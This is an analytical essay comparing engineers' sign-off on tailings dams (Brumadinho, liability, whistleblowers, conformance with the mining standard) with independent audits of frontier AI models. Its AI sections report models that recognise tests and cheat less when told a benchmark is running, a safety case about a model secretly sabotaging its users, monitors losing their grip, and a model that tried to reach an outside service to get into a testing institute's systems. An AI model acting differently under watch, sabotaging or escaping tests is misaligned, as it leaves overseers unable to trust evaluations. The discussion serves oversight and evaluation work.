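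That calculation assumes strict liability, meaning that the signer pays however careful it was. If a firm pays only for careless work, a careful large firm has much less to fear and may keep doing the work. Brazilian environmental law can impose strict liability. The London High Court held BHP strictly liable for Fundão under that law, and alternatively liable under the civil code (*Município de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). BHP was a part-owner, while TÜV SÜD was only an inspector. If the Munich court extended strict liability to an inspector, good firms would have almost as much reason as bad ones to avoid the work.

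Insurance can make signing riskier. Engineering firms buy professional liability cover, which pays for their mistakes up to a fixed limit, but an insurer may exclude a whole class of work at the next renewal. A firm that loses its cover for tailings dams has to risk its own assets or give up the work, however good its engineers are. Insurance contracts are mostly private, so nobody outside the industry has a good count of how often firms have lost cover this way.

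The supply of experienced engineers is a tighter limit. The world has some 3,250 active tailings sites, so the industry would need about 650 experienced engineers of record if each could look after five. A complex dam needs someone with decades of experience, whom universities can't produce quickly, and a firm may fill the gap as AMEC did at Mount Polley. Any rule that scares a few dozen senior engineers into early retirement could therefore leave dams with worse signers.

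None of this excuses knowingly false declarations. Severe penalties for lying don't hurt honest engineers, as long as courts can tell a lie from a mistake. This is easier when the criterion is written down in advance. Under a fixed minimum safety factor of 1.3, signing off on a dam at 1.09 is an obvious breach. Because the norm let TÜV SÜD choose its own minimum, courts in two countries have to work out what its engineers believed in 2018.

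Brasil de Fato describes a similar difficulty in the case against the operator, Vale. Brazilian authorities fined the company partly for issuing the stability declaration even though the dam's safety factor fell short of best practice. Vale challenged the fine in the Superior Court of Justice, arguing that its conduct did not meet the legal definition of corruption.

### Pay, complaints and retaliation under the Standard

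Punishing a bad signature raises the cost of saying yes. The Standard mostly works on the other side, by lowering the cost of saying no:

- Requirement 8.3 ties part of the bonus or performance review of people responsible for a dam to public safety and the dam's integrity. Long-term incentives for the relevant executives should also take tailings management into account.
- Requirement 11.5 has the operator recognise, reward and protect from retaliation any employee or contractor who reports a problem. The operator must also reply promptly and say what it did.
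- Requirement 12.1 has the accountable executive set up a formal, confidential, written process for handling concerns about safety or legal compliance.
- Requirement 12.2 forbids the operator to dismiss, discriminate against or otherwise retaliate against a whistleblower who has reported such a concern in good faith.

These rules would have only partly protected Potamos, the consultancy that reported a safety factor of 1.06 at Brumadinho. Requirement 11.5 covers contractors, so the Vale manager's reported order to list the firm's contracts and stop work on them would have been a plain breach. But Vale could still have turned down the firm's next proposal on price, and a ban on retaliation does little to protect a firm from that.

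The complaints process also stays inside the company, under an executive who may have approved the decision being challenged. British Columbia gives an engineer a better option, because its rule sends an unresolved safety deficiency to the chief inspector within days.

Bonuses probably have the weakest effect of the four. A mine manager might earn $50,000 for meeting a production target and $20,000 for dam safety. By December, the manager knows whether the mine has produced enough to earn the first bonus. The dam will almost certainly still be standing then, sound or not, so the manager collects the safety bonus. A safety bonus changes behaviour only if it depends on something the manager does, such as answering every recommendation from the review board on time.

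### Whistleblowers inside AI companies

AI developers pay many of their staff in shares, which ties employees' wealth to the next release far more tightly than a bonus ties a mine manager's wealth to the mine's performance. A safety lead with $10 million in shares loses $200,000 if a delayed launch lowers their value by 2 per cent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

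California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers some protection. It forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

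The act gives this protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover an engineer on the product team who notices that someone has switched off a filter, or an outside evaluator, even one who works in the developer's office. The danger must also be very large, since the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Other Californian law protects employees in general who report illegal conduct, but a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

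European law comes closer to giving outside signers the protection they need. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and forbids retaliation such as blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services early. A European firm in Potamos's position that reported an AI developer's breach would have had legal protection against losing its existing contracts in retaliation, but no right to new ones.

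Neither law deals much with a person who merely refuses to sign. A signer may just decline and explain the reasons to the client in confidence, without reporting anything as a whistleblower would. A contract could easily close that gap by guaranteeing the full fee whatever the answer, forbidding the developer to end the engagement between the draft and final findings, and requiring any refusal to be sent automatically to a named authority. The evaluator would then never have to choose between staying silent and becoming a whistleblower.

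### Safe harbours for AI auditors

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In AI the term covers several kinds of protection. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards often violate the developer's terms of use, and a safe harbour would stop the company from closing their accounts or suing them for honest safety work. The public would lose almost nothing. An auditor who wants protection from lawsuits over a mistaken opinion asks for much more, because people harmed by the mistake may lose the right to sue.

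Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice, and they warn against leaving a "liability gap". The condition is sensible, but AI auditing has little established practice yet, so a court could not easily judge whether three weeks of testing was careless. Accreditation, which they also recommend, would have to come before the protection, or at least at the same time.

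Another kind of safe harbour protects the developer. A Californian bill of 2025, SB 813, proposed to give developers some protection in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek audits, but it would also have meant that they lost far more if an auditor refused to sign. Vale needed a positive declaration to keep its dam in operation, and an auditor under SB 813 could have faced similar pressure from a developer that wanted the legal protection.

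### Who could sue an AI auditor, and for how much?

Most people who rely on an audit have no contract with the auditor. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that a lender could not sue accountants for carelessness in approving a failing company's books, because such claims would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He ruled that they could still be sued for fraud. Courts have since allowed carelessness claims from some people who the auditor knew would use the report, and the rules vary from place to place.

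The people who could bring claims over a frontier model far outnumber one company's lenders. If the model helped someone attack a power grid, the victims might include millions of people who had never used it or heard of its auditor. If an auditor charges $500,000 for a limited audit that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion claim, its expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee. No commercial firm that could pay such a claim would accept those terms.

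Liability also stops working as a deterrent for losses that big. An evaluator with $10 million goes bankrupt at $10 million, so liability gives it no more reason to avoid a $5 billion disaster than a $50 million one. The victims would recover very little. The auditing profession also has the problem of relying on very few giant firms, and their number fell from five to four worldwide when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its part in the Enron scandal. If only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, they will know that a government may hesitate to ruin one of them.

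Insurers exist to take on losses that one firm can't carry, but in 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to them to carry explicit AI cover. Two of them work for a company that insures AI, so they have an interest in that requirement, but the argument for it is good. An insurer that must pay for an accident wants an honest audit beforehand and, unlike the developer, gains nothing from an early launch.

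Under the main international nuclear conventions, the operator of a plant alone is liable for an accident, so suppliers and inspectors don't each need insurance against a meltdown. AI law could work similarly, with the developer paying for catastrophic harm, since a company with quarterly revenue in the billions can pay far more than its auditor. The auditor would still be liable for careless work, up to perhaps several times its fee, and liable without limit for statements it knew to be false.

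The cap would make auditing insurable, but careless auditors would then have little to fear from the courts. Other penalties would have to deter carelessness, and they could be much faster than a trial. An accrediting body that reran a sample of tests could suspend an auditor within months, before anyone was hurt. Brazil's courts, by contrast, will not question Namba about his signature until the summer of 2027.

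## What a reviewer can know about a dam and about a model

Penalizing reviewers for careless sign-offs makes sense only if a careful reviewer could have found the problem. For dams that is usually true, because engineers can measure most of what keeps a slope standing and understand the main ways it can fail. Reviewers of frontier models can use tests to answer some narrow questions well, but they have no theory that connects the results to what a model will do in untested situations.

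### Measuring a dam

A crew can test the strength of tailings in place. In a vane test, they push a small four-bladed paddle into the ground, turn it until the material gives way, and keep turning it to measure how much strength remains. A cone test records resistance and water pressure at each depth. The speed of vibrations through the tailings shows how stiff they are, and gauges left in the dam track water pressure for years. Engineers had done all of this at Brumadinho before the collapse. Robertson and colleagues combined those results with aerial and satellite images to map the dam's internal layers in three dimensions.

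Soil mechanics turns such measurements into predictions. An engineer who knows the load and the friction between the grains can calculate how far the factor of safety will fall if the water rises by two metres. They can then compare the result with a long record of slopes that held or failed, which is why engineers trust minimums such as 1.3 and 1.5. The method is least reliable for the ground between boreholes. At Mount Polley the theory was adequate, but nobody had drilled into the clay that gave way.

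### Deciding in advance what to do about a bad reading

The American engineer Ralph Peck set out the observational method in a 1969 lecture. An engineer using it designs for the most likely conditions, works out what the instruments would show if conditions were worse, and prepares a remedy for each case in advance. Peck warned that the method doesn't work if nobody can change the design during construction. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* requires operators to set measurable limits for a dam's performance. When a reading falls outside those limits, the operator follows a "trigger action response plan" or relies on another critical control.

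Take an invented point in a slope where the material overhead weighs 500 kilopascals, the friction term tan φ is 0.6 and the shear stress is 120. A plan for it might look like this:

| Water pressure (kPa) | Factor of safety | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | Routine readings |
| 220 | 1.4 | Check the gauge and read it daily |
| 240 | 1.3 | Stop adding tailings and start building a supporting berm |
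| 300 | 1.0 | None: the slope fails |

If the pressure rises by 2 kilopascals a day, the mine has 30 days between the order to build a berm and the failure. That is enough time if the berm takes 20 days to build, but if it takes 40, the order has to come earlier, at 220 kilopascals. The method works only if the time between the warning and the failure is longer than the time needed to notice the warning, decide what to do and do it.

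Brittle failures don't give that much time. When loose, wet tailings begin to collapse, the collapse itself raises the water pressure, so the gauge may read 200 until the last few seconds. The Standard's rule on brittle failures (Requirements 4.6 and 7.2) therefore relies on conservative design instead of monitoring.

An engineer can design conservatively by assuming that the tailings have already liquefied. Suppose the load on a slope is 100, and its strength is 150 normally but 60 after liquefaction. Liquefaction then lowers the factor of safety from 1.5 to 0.6. A berm that adds 60 of resistance raises the lower factor to 1.2, and the slope should hold whether a drill, a storm or slow creep sets off the liquefaction. The signer no longer has to predict the trigger, which can be hard to identify even after a failure, as investigators' continuing dispute over Brumadinho shows. But a berm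 that size is expensive, so an operator has a reason to prefer a consultant who says the tailings cannot liquefy.

### What the instruments at Brumadinho showed

The ground radar, survey markers and inclinometers at Brumadinho gave no warning. The danger was the high water level near the foot of the dam, which persisted two and a half years after the mine stopped adding tailings. But water levels were generally steady or slowly falling, so the gauges would not have triggered a response plan either.

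The satellite images that Robertson and colleagues studied after the collapse also showed the lower part of the dam moving outward by 10 to 30 millimetres in its last year, and the face moving somewhat faster in the wet season. Neither sign alone would have pointed to a collapse. The rain's effect was also hard to see. Damp tailings above the water level hold together partly by suction, like a sandcastle, and heavy rain reduced that suction by up to 15 kilopascals. In the panel's computer simulations, that loss alone was too small to bring down the dam.

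Older cone tests had nevertheless indicated that the tailings were mostly loose and saturated, and vane, cone and some laboratory tests had shown that the material lost strength sharply once it gave way. The panel had the benefit of hindsight and needed new tests and an electron microscope to explain this brittleness, but a reviewer in 2018 did not need the explanation. The reviewer could not have known from the evidence when the dam would collapse, but could have known that it might collapse without warning and that its calculated margin was 9 per cent, and these were sufficient reason not to sign.

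### Three claims a test can support

OpenAI, in guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, sorts the claims that an evaluation can test into three kinds. The examples below are invented:

| Kind of claim | A statement somebody could sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Version 3 broke into the test network in 4 attempts out of 10 | Whether better prompting would raise the rate |
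| Safeguard performance | The filters stopped 2,970 of 3,000 disguised requests | Disguises that nobody tried |
| Comparison | Version 3 gave dangerous help less often than version 2 under the same conditions | Whether either version is safe enough |

Tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't, because one successful break-in is proof, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly. OpenAI wants evaluators to explain how they checked for misleading results. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring and get credit for a task it didn't do, or it may refuse a task it could do, so the test misses that ability.

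A perfect test score does not rule out failures in use. A model that fails on average once in every thousand uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row, by the same arithmetic as for design floods. Over a million uses, that model would fail about a thousand times. The 5 per cent figure also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

There is some evidence that reviewers can use public data to predict how a model will misbehave. OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to predict how its models would misbehave once deployed, then checked the predictions against private records. The predictions held up even though the conversations were two to three years old. They were least accurate for technical work and for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and whose failures may do the most damage.

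Developers' own conclusions reflect this uneven knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic assessed these weapons risks by giving the model tasks and grading the answers. It had much less evidence on whether the model might itself act harmfully, and a few incidents during cybersecurity tests led it to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from such behaviour from "very low" to "low".

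### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 does a similar job for one danger, that the model might secretly work against the people using it. The argument has four main claims:

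1. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, make dangerous hidden goals unlikely.
2. The company's assessment found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans, combined with monitoring, would make ambitious harm very difficult.

This format lets a reviewer attack one claim at a time and see, for instance, that claim 2 is worth little if claim 3 is false. At Brumadinho, a similar document would have had to include the claim "a factor of 1.05 is an adequate minimum", followed by a citation that did not support it. But a safety case only organises existing evidence, and claim 3 needs evidence about whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

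### When a model recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6 for signs that it would sabotage safety research. Anthropic published the results, which compare it with two earlier models:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned that it was being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, picked the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
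| When asked, recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the pairs. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests but mentioned them least, so an evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that the problem was going away. The institute found no sabotage but cautioned that the model might sabotage work very rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught.

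A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real work also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

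*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The experiment put models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent with the added line, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line revealed that there was a benchmark and also hinted at what it measured.

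Anthropic tracks the problem by having an investigator, equipped with tools for reading a model's internal signals, go through audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's scoring linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A reviewer deciding whether to sign would need that estimate. The reviewer could allow for an error that always ran one way, but Hsu and Arnesen found tests that made models look worse than they were, and peralice found one that made a model look better.

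*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark that measures how easily models recognise a given test. An evaluator could publish that figure next to the test result, much as an engineer reports a gauge's calibration. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside reviewer could use this method only if the developer gave access to the model's internals. The researchers also knew what behaviour to look for, because they had created it themselves.

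### Monitoring a model in use

Developers can apply a kind of observational method to a released model. If a model normally gives dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations, the developer might commit in advance to investigate if the rate reaches 2 in 100,000 and to restore the previous version if it reaches 5. This method suits harm that accumulates from many small failures.

Other failures are brittle. A single successful attack on a hospital network, or the theft of the model itself, may do most of its damage before anybody reads a report. Automated monitors have an advantage over a mine's instruments because they can block an action before it takes effect, whereas no machine can hold up a slope that has begun to liquefy. But the monitors must first recognise the action as dangerous, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are losing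 several of the properties that make their misbehaviour detectable.

The brittle-failure rule suggests a second safeguard, which is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit what it can access. A model that summarises hospital records doesn't need permission to delete them. A reviewer can check the model's permissions without knowing whether it would misuse them.

### How the differences cut

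Sign-off is easier for a dam than for an AI model in that a dam does not react to inspection. A faulty gauge does not change its readings because an auditor is visiting. The people around the dam may react, as did the consultant who relaxed Brumadinho's water-level limits. An AI reviewer has to consider that both the developer's staff and the model may react.

Testers can copy a model, pause it and retest it as often as they like, whereas engineers cannot build ten copies of a dam and load each one until it breaks. Samples of tailings may also be damaged on the way to the laboratory. Two evaluators who disagree about a model can run the same tests on the same version. But repetition removes only random error. Suppose a model cheats 34 per cent of the time in real work and 7 per cent when it recognises a test. A thousand runs of a test it recognises would put the rate at 7 per cent, plus or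 minus about 1.6 points. A hundred thousand runs would narrow the margin to 0.16 points, but the estimate would still be 7 per cent instead of 34.

A larger advantage is that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers. A mine operator can stop adding waste to a dam, but the existing waste stays behind it, and the dam at Brumadinho collapsed long after the last tailings went in.

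Models can change faster than dams, which makes them harder to review. Samarco was raising Fundão unusually fast, by about 13 metres a year on the side that failed, but a review board that met every few months could still see most of what had changed. A model may change every week, so a review as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic could be eleven changes out of date by the time it ended. Automated tests make up for some of this difference, because a developer can rerun thousands of them overnight after each change. A running total like the Deviance Accountability Report would show when small changes had added up to something that needed a person's judgement again.

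It is easier to predict what a dam failure would affect than what a model failure would. Under the Standard, the breach analysis for dams classed High or above, where the contents can flow, should estimate when the tailings would arrive, how deep and fast they would be, and how much they would leave behind. A general-purpose model has millions of users, some of whom connect it to systems the developer has never heard of. The developer can make part of this easier to trace by restricting access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 directly only to vetted people and organisations, so a reviewer could at least list them and ask what each had connected it to.

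A model can also do harm inside the company before release, which is a problem for any scheme that requires a signature only at launch. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for this reason. Testing can be dangerous too. In an AISI cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems (AISI reported no damage). A tailings dam is in service from its first stage, so reviewers don't wait until it is finished. Likewise, the first signature for a model should come before staff give it access to the company's own code and computers.

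Finally, one flaw in a model can affect every user at once, because every copy of a model version has the same weaknesses and a trick that works on one works on all of them. Dams vary in design, and when one fails the damage stays in one river basin. A wrong sign-off on a model can therefore do more harm. A good one is also more valuable, since a single thorough review covers every user and developers can fix a model on their servers for everyone at the same time, whereas the mining industry would have to repair its dams one by one.

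### Is it too early to sign?

A signature can do harm when the science behind it is immature, because people rely on it and become less careful. Stability declarations reassured Vale's directors, and also the mining agency when it chose which dams to inspect. Dam engineers at least had a century of failures to learn from, whereas AI has had no comparable series of disasters to show which test scores precede one. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so the evidence could get worse while demand for signatures grows. On this view, an official-looking certificate would be worse than admitting that nobody knows whether a model is safe, and an early standard might lock in methods that later prove useless.

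This is a strong argument against certifying that a model is "safe", but a weaker one against certifying that five named attacks failed against version 3, which an evaluator can establish today. If certification waited for the science to mature, developers would keep releasing models on their own judgement, relying on the same immature science and with more incentive than an independent evaluator to be optimistic.

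A reviewer can also decline to give an assessment. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and related behaviour, received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results meant much. (AISI saw few such mentions in its own tests, perhaps because its scenarios were harder to recognise.) Better experiments would have taken a long time to build, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Anthropic published, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

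Financial auditors also decline to give an opinion when they cannot get enough evidence. This is called a disclaimer of opinion, and investors treat it as a serious warning. Apollo's statement was more useful than a weak approval would have been, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, whereas the public did not hear about the doubts at Potamos in time. Anthropic still released Opus 4.6 in February. Reviewers can stay honest by withholding a signature, but this protects other people only if something depends on the signature.

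The narrow claims that are easiest to sign may not be the ones that matter. Evaluators can say a good deal about what a model can do and how well its filters withstand known attacks, but much less about how it will act when given real power and no obvious supervision. A sign-off in late 2026 could reasonably cover the model's capabilities and filters, with a disclaimer about its behavior in those conditions. The developer would then have to treat misbehavior there as a brittle failure and keep the model away from systems where one bad action could not be undone. The reviewer could try to break those restrictions and then sign off on them if they held.

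## Whether the mining rules were adopted, checked and enforced

Six years after the Standard came out, members of ICMM, the association of large mining companies, have brought about two thirds of their tailings dams fully into line with it, but roughly nine in ten of the world's tailings dams belong to owners outside ICMM. The institute meant to certify dams has not yet certified any. Brazil made its own rules compulsory and banned the type of dam that had collapsed.

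### Two deadlines

ICMM's members promised to conform by 5 August 2023 at dams classed Very High or Extreme, and by 5 August 2025 at all the others. The first deadline covered about 250 dams. Aidan Davy, ICMM's chief operating officer, admitted in ESG Investor's *Mining on Journey to “Holistic” Approach to Tailings Management* that a significant number were not yet fully compliant, and called this "no surprise". After the second deadline ICMM published percentages, which appear in CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance* and Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025):

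| Members' dams, August 2025 | In full conformance |
|---|---|
| All 836 | 67% |
| Very High and Extreme | Over 80% |
| High, Significant and Low | 53–65%, depending on the class |
| North America | 58% |
| Africa (115 dams) | 62% |

The companies rightly started with the dams that could do the most harm. But members had 238 dams in the top two classes for potential harm in early 2024, according to the Church of England's *Over half the mining sector by market capitalisation now committed* (2024). If that number has barely changed, as many as 47 of those dams still did not meet the rules two years after their deadline.

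It is hard to know how far the remaining third of dams fall short of full conformance. The 77 requirements break down into 219 parts, and a dam can miss full conformance by failing very few of them. If a dam had a 99.8 per cent chance of meeting each part, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 219 would be only about 65 per cent. The remaining dams may therefore be close to conforming, or some may lack something as basic as a review board. ICMM's report gives no results for individual dams, so finding out means going through each company's own disclosures.

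Companies also have some freedom in how they rate themselves. The Standard does not define "substantial" conformance, and the mining company Gold Fields interpreted the term itself. *GISTM : Defining "Substantial" Conformance* (2023) explains why the company rated many of its assets only "partially conformant". A company that interprets the requirements strictly will look worse than one that doesn't, even if their dams are equally safe.

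### Who did the checking

ICMM wrote the protocols that its members use to judge conformance. Newmont's *GISTM ICMM Self Assessment Letter* (2023) reports that the company assessed all eleven of its Very High and Extreme dams itself. Glencore (2023) also hired outside firms, using the engineering consultancy Klohn Crippen Berger for the dams and Acorn International for social and human rights matters. It published factsheets on 15 dams that list the gaps and the dates for fixing them.

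Slides from ICMM (2026) describe the general system for its members' sustainability commitments. Companies assess every site themselves, then choose which sites to prioritise for outside validation and publish their criteria. The 67 per cent figure is a total of the companies' disclosures, so it probably mixes results that outsiders confirmed with results that only the company examined, in proportions it does not show.

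Other people may not be able to rely on even an outside assessment. Glencore says in its notice that the findings rest on subjective professional judgement and describe each dam at one point in time, and it accepts no responsibility for losses caused by errors in them. Lawyers routinely add such wording, and it doesn't mean the assessments are bad. But a family living below one of those dams has a description from the owner that the owner doesn't promise is right.

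### The Global Tailings Management Institute

When ICMM published its protocols in 2021, an investor quoted by Resources Review expected an independent institute to follow later that year. In January 2023, the Standard's three conveners committed to founding one. A year later it still wasn't operating, and Davy told Mining Technology (2024) that its structure and governance needed more work. The Global Tailings Management Institute began in January 2025. Its board has seats for the industry, Indigenous peoples, affected communities, investors, insurers, workers and regulators, among others, according to *From Voluntary to Binding* (2026), a report by the sustainable development think tank IISD.

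The institute plans to accredit independent auditors, who will audit dams against the Standard and certify those that pass. Mining companies and state-owned enterprises can join as signatories, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. Signatories agree to audits and certification, and UNEP suggests they may get better insurance terms in return.

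In February 2026 the institute got its first chief executive, Ed Toms. He told CIM Magazine that auditors interpret the Standard differently, so the same dam might pass with one and fail with another. A new technical committee is to write common protocols, and the institute is building a database for receiving and reviewing the auditors' reports.

The protocols have been in development since April. The institute planned to present its progress and hear comments at a workshop in Denver on 8 November, but cancelled the workshop six days before without explanation. Fourteen campaign groups responded with an open letter, Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence* (2026), which asks the institute to publish a timetable and establish its independence from the industry in its rules.

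Their concern is reasonable. As Toms acknowledges, the institute needs large companies to join before others will follow, so it has a reason not to frighten them away. Accreditation would let it remove bad auditors, but if each mine still chooses and pays an auditor from the approved list, certification will keep two features of the audit system that failed in Gujarat.

### Owners who never joined

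By January 2024, 77 of the 244 listed mining companies that investors were tracking had committed to the Standard, and they made up 52 per cent of the group's market value. Another 126, with 35 per cent of the value, had given no formal response or followed some other standard. The Church of England, whose pensions board leads the investors' campaign, describes these 126 as smaller companies. But its figures put their average value at about $5 billion, slightly more than that of the 53 companies outside ICMM that had committed. A few very large companies may account for much of that average, but size alone doesn't explain which companies did not commit.

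Investors do have a way to press listed companies. The pensions board has said it will vote against the chairs of those that take no action on tailings. It has no vote at a privately owned mine or at a dam whose owner has disappeared, and little influence over most state firms. (State ownership need not keep a company out: Codelco, Chile's state copper producer, belongs to ICMM.)

Nobody knows how many dams investors cannot influence. In January 2024, a registry that investors were helping to compile already held more than 14,000 facilities in 77 countries, and they expected it to grow by tens of thousands. The usual estimate for the whole world is 8,500. ICMM's 836 dams are equal to about 6 per cent of 14,000.

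The most detailed data also come from listed companies. Franks, Stringer and colleagues (2021), in *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks*, compiled the answers to a request that investors sent in April 2019, which reached 726 companies. Only 107 disclosed information, though some of the others may have had no dams. Abandoned, state-owned and privately owned dams were outside the survey. Among the 1,743 dams in it:

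- 10 per cent had at some point failed to get confirmation that they were stable, or had given an independent engineer notable concern. For active upstream dams the figure was 18.3 per cent.
- For 29 per cent, nobody had formally studied what a catastrophic failure would do downstream.
- For 15 per cent, the company could not report complete engineering records.

The companies used 62 different schemes for classifying consequences. ICMM members generally reported fewer stability problems than other companies, which fits the view that management affects dam stability. But the companies reported these figures themselves, so a low rate can result from safe dams or from poor records.

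### Jagersfontein and Sino-Metals

On 11 September 2022 a dam at an old diamond mine in Jagersfontein, South Africa, broke and sent tailings into the town, killing two people, according to the Church of England. A private company was still reprocessing old diamond waste there and putting the residue behind the dam, though the investors describe it as a legacy site. In 2007 a South African court had ruled that the mine's old dumps fell outside the country's mining act, which left the mining ministry without its usual authority over them.

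Modern Mining (2026) reports that an investigation raised concerns about the Jagersfontein dam's design, foundations and oversight, and found that there may have been signs of instability before the breach. An engineer of record and an outside reviewer are supposed to examine these things. But the Standard could help there only if the owner chose to adopt it or the government imposed something similar.

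In February 2025 a tailings dam failed at Sino-Metals' copper plant near Kitwe, Zambia, releasing acidic waste into streams that feed the Kafue, the country's most important river. Kitwe had to shut off its water supply. Sino-Metals is a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned group that does not belong to ICMM, so neither the association's membership rules nor a pension fund's vote had much influence over it.

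Early reports put the spill at about 50 million litres, or roughly 50,000 tonnes. Drizit, a consultancy that Sino-Metals hired to assess the pollution, later estimated 1.5 million tonnes. Sino-Metals ended Drizit's contract shortly before the final report was due, citing breaches of contract. Whether or not those claims were justified, Sino-Metals could dismiss its assessor, as Vale could at Brumadinho.

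The two collapses are evidence that a code binding mainly large listed companies leaves many dangerous dams uncovered. Neither owner had adopted the Standard's requirements, so the collapses are not evidence that those requirements are ineffective.

### Can the failure record show an effect?

Modern Mining argues that the failures of 2025 show implementation falling behind the risks. That may be true of mining as a whole, but it is weak evidence about dams that conform to the Standard. In *Re-imagining tailings*, Cartwright, Chavez Matus and colleagues at ICMM count more than 250 recorded failures worldwide since 1915, or a little over two a year. They point to changes the Standard has made inside companies, such as board oversight and independent review. These changes are real, but they don't yet show that fewer dams are collapsing.

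Too few dams fail for a five-year record to show whether the Standard has reduced the risk. Suppose the world has 8,500 tailings dams and three now fail each year. If ICMM's 836 dams were average, about 1.5 of them would fail in five years, and the chance of no failures would be 23 per cent. If the Standard had halved the risk, that chance would be 48 per cent, only about twice as high. It would take roughly ten years for the chance of no failures at average risk to fall to about 5 per cent, and most of the dams had until August 2025 to conform, so those years started late.

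Five years with another collapse would also be hard to interpret. The dam might have conformed in every respect, it might have been one of the 33 per cent that didn't, or it might have had a flaw that the company had reported and was about to fix.

Stability problems are much more common than collapses, so they would show an effect sooner. If 10 per cent of ICMM's dams, or about 84, had a reported problem, a fall to 42 would be easy to see. Investors could ask about problems in the past twelve months. The question that Franks and colleagues analysed covered problems "at any point" in a dam's history, so a dam that had ever had one would always be counted. Investors would have to expect the twelve-month figure to rise at first, since better reviewers find more problems.

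### The critics and the industry's reply

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, and Deanna Kemp, who studies mining's effects on communities, sat on the expert panel that drafted the Standard. Their book *Credibility Crisis* (2021) treats the Standard as the product of a political negotiation in which the industry wanted to restore its credibility, but the text needed its consent. That helps explain why the Standard sets detailed duties for executives and reviewers but bans nothing.

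Campaign groups including Earthworks and MiningWatch Canada published a rival set of rules, *Safety First*, in 2020 and revised it in 2022. It would ban new upstream dams and new dams close above inhabited areas, require the consent of affected communities, and make operators set money aside for closure and accidents. A dam would have to meet the strictest design criteria if its failure could kill even one person. The Standard applies those criteria from the outset only if a failure would probably kill more than a hundred people or is classed as Extreme on other grounds. *Safety First* therefore fits the Standard's own aim of zero deaths better, but it is more expensive.

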